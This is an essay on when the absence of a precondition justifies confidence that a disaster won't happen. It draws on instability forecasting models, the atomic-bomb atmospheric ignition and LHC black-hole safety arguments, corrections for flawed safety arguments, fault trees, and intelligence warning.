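The best result comes from a model of political instability that covers civil wars, genocides, the collapse of states and the overthrow of democracies, but not invasions like those of 1973 and 2022. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues in the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA, published the model in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They identified 141 outbreaks of instability between 1955 and 2003 and had usable data for 117.

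Outbreaks like these began in only about 1.9% of country-years (one country in one year), so the researchers compared each outbreak with three similar cases in which none occurred. For a 1969 outbreak in sub-Saharan Africa, for example, they randomly picked three countries in the region that had stayed stable from at least 1965 to 1971. They then compared conditions in all four countries in 1967, two years before the outbreak.

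Four conditions were enough to separate most of the outbreaks from the stable cases:

- the type of government
- infant mortality, compared with the world average
- armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries
- severe discrimination by the state against a minority

The type of government mattered most. The riskiest type was a partial democracy in which rival blocs treated politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of instability were more than 30 times those of a full autocracy that matched it on the other three conditions.

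The model classified 80.3% of the outbreaks and 81.8% of the stable cases correctly. It therefore gave no alarm before 19.7% of outbreaks, and the likelihood ratio for no alarm is 19.7/81.8, or about 0.24. If the risk starts at 1.9%, the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5%, while an alarm raises it only to about 8%. More than nine in ten alarms would be false because outbreaks are so rare.

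The countries with the lowest scores were safer still. When Goldstone and colleagues ranked the cases by estimated risk, none of the 117 outbreaks fell in the lowest fifth, while about 27% of the stable cases did. Even if the true share of outbreaks in that fifth were as high as about 2.5%, a sample of 117 could contain none by chance. The likelihood ratio for such a low score could therefore be as high as 0.1, which would still be strong evidence of safety. A country gets a score this low only if several preconditions are absent together, which is much more informative than the absence of any one of them.

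However, the comparison was easier than real forecasting because the researchers left out countries that had just come out of instability or would enter it within a few years. A forecaster would find these countries the hardest to judge.

| Study | No alarm before a catastrophe | No alarm in quiet periods | Likelihood ratio for no alarm | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and Pattillo, currency crises | 75% | 85% | 0.88 | Out-of-sample |
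| Greenwood and colleagues, banking crises | 36% | 79% | 0.46 | Mostly in-sample |
| Goldstone and colleagues, political instability | 20% | 82% | 0.24 | In-sample |

The absence of an alarm looks least reassuring in the out-of-sample test, which covered currency crises. This could be because currency crises are harder to predict, since there are only three studies and each covers a different kind of event. But the absence of an alarm also looked less reassuring when researchers tested the instability model on later years.

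### How the instability model aged

Goldstone and colleagues tried to test their model on events outside the data used to fit it. They imagined an analyst in 1994 who ranked every country by its risk of instability each year until 2004, using only data from earlier years. The test covered 1,246 country-years, of which they had used only 200 to build the model. But they had chosen the four conditions by studying the whole period up to 2003, so the imaginary analyst already knew which conditions to look for.

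Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, extended the test to later years. They found that the model's accuracy had varied a good deal over time. It was highest in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues happened to use for their test, and relatively poor in the more recent period.

Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings that began in late 2010 did not fully explain the decline, although the uprisings broke out in autocracies, which the model treats as relatively safe. They also found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

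A moderate loss of accuracy makes the absence of an alarm much less reassuring. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model once correctly classified 80% of outbreaks and 80% of stable cases, but now correctly classifies only 65% of each. The likelihood ratio for no alarm rises from 0.25 (20/80) to 0.54 (35/65). For a country with a 2% prior risk, the estimate after no alarm should then be 1.1%, about twice the 0.5% implied by the old accuracy.

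Warning signs can also lose their value because people act on them. Berg and Pattillo point out that governments and lenders may respond to a signal and avoid the crisis, and that policymakers tend to respond to the most obvious indicators from the last crisis. If every government builds up its reserves after a crisis caused by low reserves, that precondition disappears. Crises caused by low reserves should then become rarer, but a larger share of the remaining crises will have other causes, and the absence of low reserves will be little evidence against those.

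### New wars in peaceful countries

Forecasting a new war in a peaceful country is much harder than forecasting that an existing war will continue, and a model's overall accuracy can hide the difference. Suppose 30 of 150 countries are at war. The next year, 27 of those wars continue and two of the 120 peaceful countries go to war. A forecaster who predicts no change is right about 145 of the 150 countries and forecasts 27 of the 29 wars, but misses both new wars, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.

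When a country is already at war, forecasters have an obvious clue about next year, but for a peaceful country they have only background conditions, which change slowly. Infant mortality and the type of government are often much the same in the year a war begins as in the five years before. Forecasters can use these conditions to identify vulnerable countries, but they are poor guides to timing. Goldstone and colleagues estimate that almost half of the countries that enter the riskiest tenth have an outbreak within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

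Such rare events are also harder to learn from. In the Task Force's data, about three outbreaks began worldwide each year on average.

When a prediction that a peaceful country will stay peaceful proves correct, the main reason is that peaceful countries rarely fall into conflict in any given year. Background conditions can still show that one peaceful country is much safer than another, but they can seldom show that a country is safer this year than last.

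### Why there is no such table for pandemics

Pandemics are too rare for a similar test. Greenwood and colleagues counted 50 banking crises between 1950 and 2016. In the same period there were three recognised flu pandemics, in 1957, 1968 and 2009. Economists can get more crises by adding countries to their data, but this does not work for pandemics, because a pandemic reaches most countries at about the same time and counts as one event.

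If a warning sign was missing before one of those three pandemics, the best estimate would be that a third of pandemics come without it, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 91%. Eighteen of the 50 banking crises came without a boom, which gives an interval of 23% to 51%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the crises are independent, and banking crises often come in waves.

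Researchers also don't know how often a precondition such as "a new flu virus is spreading in pigs" was present when no pandemic followed, because few countries tested pigs systematically even in 2009. They would need that rate to calculate a likelihood ratio for the precondition.

### Models and expert reassurances

The likelihood ratios in these studies are for statistical models, and none of the studies tests a representative sample of experts' verbal reassurances. Berg and colleagues came closest when they compared the IMF's models with credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. But these ratings and scores are issued regularly for many countries, including ones nobody is worried about.

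Most expert reassurances are answers to questions, and people tend to ask when something looks wrong. Reporters asked WHO about Ebola in 2014 because patients were dying in Guinea, and Golda Meir called her advisers together in October 1973 because Syrian tanks were gathering. Disaster is probably more likely at such times than in an ordinary year, so reassurances are likely to prove wrong more often than the rarity of disasters would suggest. But an expert may know things that a model leaves out, which would make the expert's reassurance more informative than the absence of an alarm from the model.

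To test such reassurances fairly, researchers would have to collect several hundred of them before anyone knew the outcomes, and record whether each expert argued from the absence of a precondition. The survey of international relations scholars before the invasion of Ukraine questioned many experts in advance, but only about one possible war.

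## Ruling out disaster by physics: atomic bombs and particle colliders

Early-warning models cannot show how many future catastrophes will come by pathways nobody has seen. Physicists can sometimes avoid this problem by finding a condition that every pathway would have to meet, including those nobody has thought of. They have used this approach to ask whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air, and whether a particle collider could make something that destroys the Earth.

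### Could an atomic bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain the worry. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. If that energy made the nitrogen in the surrounding air fuse too, the reaction could spread around the planet.

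Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, estimated that the chance was very low. In an interview printed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller was quickly convinced. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

The best-known version of the argument is in LA-602, a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the year after the test. Very hot air gains energy from fusion but loses it when its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the transparent air around it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of gain and called the result the safety factor, so ignition would need a safety factor below 1.

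They had no measurements, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. Even then, the safety factor never fell below 1.6, according to *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 forum post that works through the report. The report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, says that energy losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions".

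The small factor of 1.6 applies only at billions of degrees, while a bomb heats the air to millions. At lower temperatures, the losses can be thousands of times larger than the gains. Heating a small pocket of air to billions of degrees would not ignite the atmosphere either, because the particles that fusion releases travel about 57 metres through air, and a pocket smaller than that would lose their energy to the cold air outside. By the forum post's estimate, the Trinity bomb fell short of heating a large enough sphere by a factor of about 100 million.

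Bethe (1946) published a separate argument, which also covered the oceans because the US Navy was planning an underwater test. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, where fusion between hydrogen nuclei would still take billions of years to use up the hydrogen. Some nuclei might react unusually easily at a particular energy, but even assuming the strongest such effect possible, he found that the reactions would fall short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

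These arguments don't depend on knowing how a fire might start. Whether the cause was a bomb, an asteroid or some device nobody had imagined, the air would have to gain energy faster than it lost it, or the reaction would cool down and stop. This net gain is therefore a strictly necessary condition. The physicists could not have found it by studying past disasters, since the atmosphere had never caught fire.

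Showing that the condition is never met is harder because it depends on estimates for particular reactions. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going. They asked for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe wanted a new calculation before any test of an improved bomb.

In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a specially built accelerator to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, and found it less likely than LA-602 had assumed. This measurement is much better evidence for the argument than the Trinity test, because Trinity would probably have left the atmosphere intact even if the calculation had contained a mistake.

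### Cosmic rays and the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, critics worried that it might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Another fear was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Physicists could not list every dangerous object a new collider might make, but they could use cosmic rays to rule out many at once.

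Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with more energy than an LHC collision. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a safety assessment for CERN, estimated that more than 3 × 10^22 such rays had struck the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors over their lifetime. Cosmic rays had therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth and a billion on the Sun. A separate count, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), found 6 × 10^22 collisions on Earth.

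The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than these numbers make it seem. As with the quiet years of H5N1, the upper limit on the risk is roughly three divided by the number of safe trials. After 100,000 safe programmes, the risk could still be up to about 1 in 33,000 per programme. At that limit, with the 2008 population of 6.5 billion, a programme would kill about 200,000 people on average. The Sun's record lowers the limit to three in a billion, or about 20 lives. Ellis and colleagues also counted the other stars in the visible universe, which brings the total to about 10^31 programmes and makes the limit negligible.

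However, these limits apply only if cosmic-ray collisions are as dangerous as those in the LHC, and they may not be. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is almost at rest, so anything the collision creates keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through the Earth. The LHC's beams meet head-on, so some of the products could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap them. So cosmic rays might have made dangerous black holes for billions of years without any of them staying in the Earth.

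Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered this objection in several steps, first arguing that such a small black hole should decay in about 10^-27 seconds. Physicists broadly agree that black holes lose energy through Hawking radiation, but Ellis and colleagues noted that no experiment had directly detected this radiation.

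Giddings and Mangano therefore asked what would happen if the black holes were stable. Most would carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged particles, and ordinary matter slows charged particles down. The Earth would stop charged black holes with up to about half the maximum mass the LHC could produce, and the Sun would stop all of them. If high-energy collisions could make such black holes, cosmic rays would have left many of them inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, yet both still exist.

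The remaining danger was a stable, neutral black hole. The physicists knew of no consistent theory that allowed one, but they considered it anyway. It could pass through the Earth and the Sun, but a sufficiently heavy white dwarf would stop it. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star with roughly the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth.

How fast a trapped black hole would grow depends on how gravity behaves at very short distances. The theories in which the LHC could make black holes have extra dimensions, which make gravity unusually strong below a certain distance. Giddings and Mangano found that if this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges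 overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at every possible distance.

They again assumed the worst wherever they were unsure, using the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star. They also needed white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, since a strong field would interfere with incoming cosmic rays. They listed eight suitable stars, aged between about 100 million and 2.5 billion years.

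*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal dispute over the collider, criticizes how CERN presented this work. CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on black holes evaporating, whereas the 2008 report relied mainly on cosmic rays. A CERN committee then called the 2008 findings "proof" that excluded any possibility of danger, a stronger claim than Giddings and Mangano had made. The new argument did strengthen the case for safety, because it covered the possibility that black holes don't evaporate, although it is reasonable to be suspicious when the reasons for a conclusion change and the conclusion doesn't.

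### The chain reaction that was expected to die out

In *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, Harrington (1940) reassured readers of *Scientific American* that uranium experiments would not blow up New York. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which may split other nuclei. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, as an epidemic grows if each patient infects more than one other person. A French team led by Frédéric Joliot had tested uranium under water and found that the reaction died out.

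The team warned that this was perhaps true only under the conditions of its experiment. Harrington, as quoted in Anders Sandberg's blog post *Don’t Worry*, reported the warning but added that "most scientists agreed that it was very likely true in general". Leading physicists had been sceptical too. According to a history of secrecy in fission research in Physics Today, Enrico Fermi at first doubted that a split nucleus would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction. When his colleague Leo Szilard urged him to keep the research secret, he replied, "Nuts!" Fermi's team produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942.

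The French result applied only to ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons. Graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) slow neutrons down while absorbing far fewer, and engineers could also use uranium that splits more easily. Harrington was right that a chain reaction requires more than one further split per nucleus, but wrong to assume that because one tank of water did not meet this condition, no other arrangement would. Konopinski and his colleagues had looked for the conditions most favourable to a fire in the air, whereas the French team had tested one arrangement, which turned out to be poorly suited to a chain reaction.

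### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The lithium in its fuel was 40% lithium-6 and 60% lithium-7. Lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when neutrons hit it. The designers expected lithium-7 to be inert, according to Sonicbomb, a website on nuclear tests. In the explosion, it also produced tritium.

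According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, almost double the predicted maximum. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. It contaminated nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

Castle Bravo came from the laboratory that had produced LA-602, and the mistake was also about which nuclear reactions matter in an explosion. If LA-602 had underestimated the energy from fusion by a factor of two and a half, its lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to about 0.6, and the argument would no longer have ruled out ignition at every temperature. Later measurements put nitrogen fusion at less than half the rate LA-602 assumed, so it had in fact overestimated the energy, but the physicists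 could not have known this in 1946. Their other reason for reassurance was much stronger, because the Trinity bomb was 100 million times too weak to heat enough air, and an error the size of Castle Bravo's would have made no practical difference.

These two failures show how a physical argument can go wrong, but not how often.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety study can only give the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

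P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the risk if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the risk if it is flawed.

Suppose a study puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is flawed, in which case the risk is one in ten thousand. The possible flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The total risk is just over one in ten million, about a hundred times the study's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw.

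According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Using that number in the example instead of one in a billion would lower the total by only about 1%.

Ord and colleagues collected several kinds of evidence on how often scientific work contains mistakes:

- Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in every 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
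- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying errors.
- Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when giving drugs, although patients' lives could depend on it.

None of these is an error rate for safety arguments in physics. Many copying errors leave a paper's conclusion intact, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. One in a thousand is therefore only a reasonable guess for a careful argument. The figure should probably be higher for long arguments. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in an influential study of strangelets at the RHIC, an earlier American collider. The study had put the risk of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance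 of being flawed.

The RHIC's safety case had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth, but people would observe an intact Earth even if most similar planets had been destroyed, because they can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for the problem using a model of when planets form, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

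P(X|not A) is the hardest part to estimate. The table keeps the study's figure of one in a billion and the one in a thousand chance of a flaw.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |

In their own example, Ord and colleagues put the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed at one in a thousand, but they conceded that nobody had much idea what the figure should be for the LHC. They instead worked out how low it would have to be. If society would accept an average toll of 1,000 lives from running the collider, and the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

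Giddings and Mangano's work provides part of the argument for safety, and how much a flaw in that argument matters depends on which step is flawed. A mistake in the white dwarf calculation would hardly increase the danger, because there would still be reasons to expect black holes to decay or to carry a charge. If three independent arguments each had a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the arguments are unlikely to be fully independent. If there is even a one in 100,000 chance of a misunderstanding that would defeat all three, the chance of total failure is at least that high, and adding more arguments with the same weakness cannot reduce it further.

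One objection is that this reasoning would make everything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that with no plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to the LHC, because physicists had described a possible mechanism, however speculative, and switching the machine off would have avoided that risk.

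Ord and colleagues say that the correction matters mainly when the estimated risk is tiny. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw makes little difference to a forecast of 10%. But arguments about wars and financial crises are much more likely to be flawed than that, so the correction can matter for larger risks too. Suppose an analyst's argument implies a 1% chance of war. If the argument has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance of war is 30% if it is wrong, then the overall chance is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. Most of that again comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

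## What separates the reliable cases from the failures

Israel's analysts in 1973 and the physicists at Los Alamos both argued that a disaster was unlikely because a precondition was missing. The table lists their arguments with the others.

| Case | Missing condition | Why people thought it necessary | What happened | Why the argument failed or held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Syria, 1973 | Long-range aircraft | Egypt could not defeat Israel without them | Attack | Egypt lowered its aim and used missiles instead |
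| Ukraine, 2022 | Several hundred thousand troops, mobilisation | A smaller invasion would fail | Invasion | Russia attacked anyway, and failed at Kyiv |
| Asia, 1997 | Government deficits or high unemployment | Each theory of earlier crises required one of them | Currencies collapsed | Private dollar debts opened another route |
| US housing, 2008 | A deep recession | Regional price falls had come with one | Prices fell nationwide | Prices fell before the recession began |
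| Flu, 2009 | A new subtype | Hardly anyone is immune to one | Pandemic | Few young people were immune to this strain of an old subtype |
| Ebola, 2014 | Any break with the usual pattern | Earlier outbreaks had stayed small | Over 28,000 cases | The outbreak was already more scattered than earlier ones |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Much spread by people without symptoms | Isolating the sick had stopped SARS | Pandemic | Silent spread was common, but hardly anyone had looked for it |
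| MERS, since 2012 | Much spread by people without symptoms | As for COVID-19 | No sustained epidemic | Held so far |
| H5N1 flu, since 1997 | Efficient spread between people | A flu pandemic cannot happen without it | No pandemic | Held so far, but the virus could change quickly |
| Uranium, 1940 | More than one further split per nucleus | The reaction dies out otherwise | Chain reaction in 1942 | The condition was necessary, but the test covered only one arrangement |
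| Atmosphere, 1945 | Air that gains energy faster than it loses it | Any fire would die out otherwise | No ignition | Held, even on pessimistic assumptions |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Dangers that cosmic rays had not already tested | Cosmic rays would have destroyed the Earth or dense stars | No disaster | Held, with other arguments in reserve |

Most of the cases are in the table because something went wrong, so it cannot show how often such arguments fail. But it does show where they failed, which suggests six questions to ask about a new argument.

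### Six tests

1. Does every pathway need the condition, or only the pathways seen so far? Air cannot burn from any cause unless it gains energy faster than it loses it, but a currency can collapse without a government deficit. Past cases cannot settle this, so an analyst needs a reason why the disaster could not happen otherwise. Unfortunately, the conditions that pass this test often give little warning. A flu pandemic certainly needs a virus that spreads well between people, but once such a virus exists, the pandemic may already have begun.

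2. Does an attempt need the condition, or only success? This matters when somebody chooses whether to cause the disaster, because a failed attack, like Russia's on Kyiv, is still a catastrophe.

3. Has anyone measured its absence, or only assumed it? Suppose a new virus is as likely as not to spread silently, and early studies would detect this only 40% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of silent spread falls only from 50% to about 38%. Measurement alone is not enough, though. The Ukrainian analysts' troop counts were accurate, and their forecast was still wrong.

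4. Could an opponent or a changing environment supply a substitute? Egypt had a strong motive to find another way of protecting its canal crossing. Asian companies and banks had no wish to cause a crisis, but they did want cheap loans, and their borrowing opened a new route to one. Physical arguments last longer partly because nitrogen behaves the same way whether or not anyone is relying on it.

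5. Would people notice its arrival in time to act? They need more time between the first sign and the disaster than it takes to respond. Israel's war plans assumed more than 48 hours, but its spy's last warning left about ten. Ebola had been spreading in Guinea for twelve weeks before anyone identified it.

6. How often have arguments of this kind been flawed? However convincing an argument looks, the total risk is at least the chance of a flaw multiplied by the risk if there is one. Nobody has counted the flaws in forecasts of war, but they are surely far more common than in careful physics.

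These tests have the same weakness as the precondition that economists added after 1997. They fit outcomes that were already known, and nobody has tried them on new forecasts. An argument can also fail the tests and still reach the right conclusion. In April 2021, someone might have said that Russia would not invade Ukraine because it had too few troops to conquer it. That argument confuses attempting an invasion with succeeding at one, but Russia did not invade that spring. When an argument fails a test, the forecaster should rely less on it and more on the base rate and any other evidence.

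### Fault trees and the routes nobody listed

Engineers use fault-tree analysis as a more formal way to check whether an accident needs a particular condition. They work backwards from the accident, listing the combinations of failures that are enough to cause it.

Suppose a chemical tank overheats if the power fails (A) and the backup generator does not start (B). It also overheats if a cooling pipe bursts (C) and the operator does not shut a valve in time (D). The chances over a year might be:

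- A and B: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02
- C and D: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

The total risk is about 2.5% a year. If the owner installs a power supply that cannot fail, A disappears and the first route closes. The risk falls by about 80%, to 0.5%, but the tank can still overheat. A power failure would be a necessary condition for overheating only if it were part of every combination that causes it.

Multiplying the chances assumes that the failures are independent. If the storm that cuts the power floods the generator so often that it fails half the time it is needed, the first route's chance rises from 2% to 10%. The ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 went wrong in a similar way.

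The calculation also leaves out any route that the engineers did not think of. If there is one with a 1% chance, the new power supply cuts the total risk from about 3.5% to 1.5%, which is little more than half. The owner, looking at the diagram, believes the remaining risk is 0.5%.

Nuclear regulators call this gap "completeness uncertainty". *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) explains how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with it. (A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, uses fault trees to estimate the risk of a reactor accident.) The guidance distinguishes between omissions that analysts know about and those they don't.

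A nuclear plant's analysts may know, for example, that their risk model leaves out earthquakes, or accidents that happen while the reactor is shut down. They can extend the model, or they can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate, as the Los Alamos physicists did, and show that even then the omitted events add little risk.

Nobody can calculate the risk from a failure that nobody has imagined. For these, Drouin and colleagues turn to other protections:

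- defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead straight to disaster
- safety margins, which means building things to withstand more than the calculations require
- monitoring, to catch unexpected problems after a change.

A nuclear plant's layers of defence and safety margins help protect against accidents with many different causes. A strong building around a reactor can hold in radioactive material whether a faulty pump or an earthquake caused the damage. So operators who want to change how a plant runs must keep these protections as well as show that the calculated risk is low.

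*The Illusion of Risk Control* (Motet and Bieder, 2017) is more pessimistic about such lists. Engineers used to treat the circumstances that can cause an accident as a finite set, and added each surprise to the list after it happened. The book's opening chapter argues that the set is not finite in complex systems, so nobody can complete the list.

Even if there are many unlisted routes to an accident, their combined risk could be very small. A combined thousand years of operation across similar plants without an accident would suggest a risk of no more than about 0.3% per plant per year from all routes together, listed or not. This limit holds only while the plants and their surroundings stay much the same.

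### Can better warning prevent surprise?

Intelligence services keep lists of steps a country might take before attacking, such as calling up reserves or moving supplies forward. American agencies began compiling these lists in the late 1940s. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, describes an indication as a symptom of what may happen, not a certainty.

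Grabo trusts large military build-ups more than political indicators. A country has to take few political steps before attacking, and it can easily hide or fake them. A sudden build-up of forces far beyond what defence requires is harder to explain away, and she thinks it probably means the country intends to use them or expects to have to. An analyst following this rule would have taken the build-ups of October 1973 and early 2022 more seriously, but might also have raised a false alarm in April 2021.

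One missing item on a long list is very weak evidence of safety. A country preparing for war may take only some of the steps, and its enemies will see only some of those. Suppose, with invented figures, that an intelligence service would see ten of the 100 items on a list before a war and three in ordinary times. On average, any one item would be missing 90% of the time before a war and 97% of the time otherwise. That is a likelihood ratio of about 0.93, so one missing item lowers the odds of war by only about 7%, unless there is a special reason to think an attacker could not do without it. Seeing none of the items would be far more reassuring, as very low scores were in the model of political instability, provided that the attacker is not hiding everything.

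In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because every remedy has drawbacks. He considered the usual proposals, such as assuming the worst, appointing a devil's advocate or merging agencies. Leaders don't have time for some, and others create new problems while solving old ones.

Two intelligence failures less than a year apart involved opposite mistakes, and a rule that corrected one would have encouraged the other. In October 1973, American officials dismissed raw reports of war preparations because analysts had concluded in their finished analysis that war was unlikely. A Senate committee found that in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, decision-makers had paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to the finished analysis.

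New institutions may not help much either. Betts lists six reforms proposed for Israel after the 1973 war, including a central office for assessing intelligence. He names an equivalent of each that the United States already had, yet the United States also failed to foresee the war.

Grabo rejects the idea that intelligence failures are inevitable. She points out that significant signs have nearly always preceded them, which analysts ignored, misjudged or failed to present convincingly, and she thinks people can learn from this. But Betts's followers also accept that the signs were there. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes the paradox, drawn from Betts's work, that accurate signals always exist before a major failure and yet failures are inevitable.

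Finding signals before failures doesn't show that those signals predict failure unless we also count how often similar signals appeared and no failure followed. Grabo's claim that the minority has usually been right in warning failures has the same gap, because it leaves out people who predicted wars that never happened.

Grabo and Betts could both be right. Betts denies that any reform can eliminate errors, and Grabo agrees that some will always happen but hopes that training can make them rarer and less harmful. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings range from full success to complete failure, with many outcomes in between. The American warnings in early 2022, for instance, were correct but did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

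A CIA review of a later book by Betts says he wants policymakers to accept that disasters will occasionally happen. If he is right, they should not let a country's safety depend on accurate forecasts.

### When to prepare for something unlikely

Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year he told worried colleagues who predicted war that they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice," he said. A government that had disbanded its army on his advice would have been defenceless in both world wars.

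A simple rule for such decisions is to prepare when

probability of the disaster × loss that preparing would avoid > cost of preparing

In deciding whether to take a precaution, only the loss it would prevent matters. If a small country would be overrun with or without a warning, mobilising gains it little. A precaution is worthwhile if the probability of the catastrophe is higher than the precaution's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. For example, if dispersing a fleet costs $100 million and would save $5 billion in an attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of an attack is above 2%.

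Grabo thinks that a judgement in early December 1941 that Japan had even a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have led the United States to disperse its fleet. Suppose an analyst starts from 10% but then notices that a familiar precondition is absent. If this absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.24, as good as the best of the early-warning models, the chance of an attack falls to 2.6%. The table uses invented costs to show how that drop should affect the decision on each precaution, considered on its own.

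| Precaution | Cost | Avoidable loss | Worthwhile above | At 10% | At 2.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reconnaissance flights | $10 million | $2 billion | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Dispersing the fleet | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Full mobilisation | $600 million | $10 billion | 6% | Yes | No |

The argument is good. It lowers the estimated risk by about three quarters and saves the cost of a full mobilisation, but the fleet should still disperse. Leaving it in harbour would be justified only if the likelihood ratio were below about 0.18.

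The Ukrainian analysts of January 2022 reasoned this way when they called a full-scale invasion unlikely but still urged the country to prepare for war. Anyone who followed their advice would have been better prepared for the attack.

One objection is that precautions against unlikely events nearly always look wasteful afterwards. At a 2.6% chance of attack, the fleet would disperse about 38 times for every attack. That would cost $3.8 billion, less than the $5 billion it would save, but the public would see 37 false alarms first. According to Betts, after the alarm of May 1973 came to nothing, Israel's chief of staff complained that he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. Grabo opposes always assuming the worst because an intelligence service that did so would lose all credibility. She also warns that mobilising can frighten an enemy into striking first. Lost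 credibility and the risk of provoking an attack belong in the calculation along with the money.

People can often use the rule without knowing the probability accurately. If a precaution is worthwhile above 2%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 5% or 15%. The rule is least useful when people multiply an enormous loss by a tiny probability that is little more than a guess, because the answer then depends on the guess.

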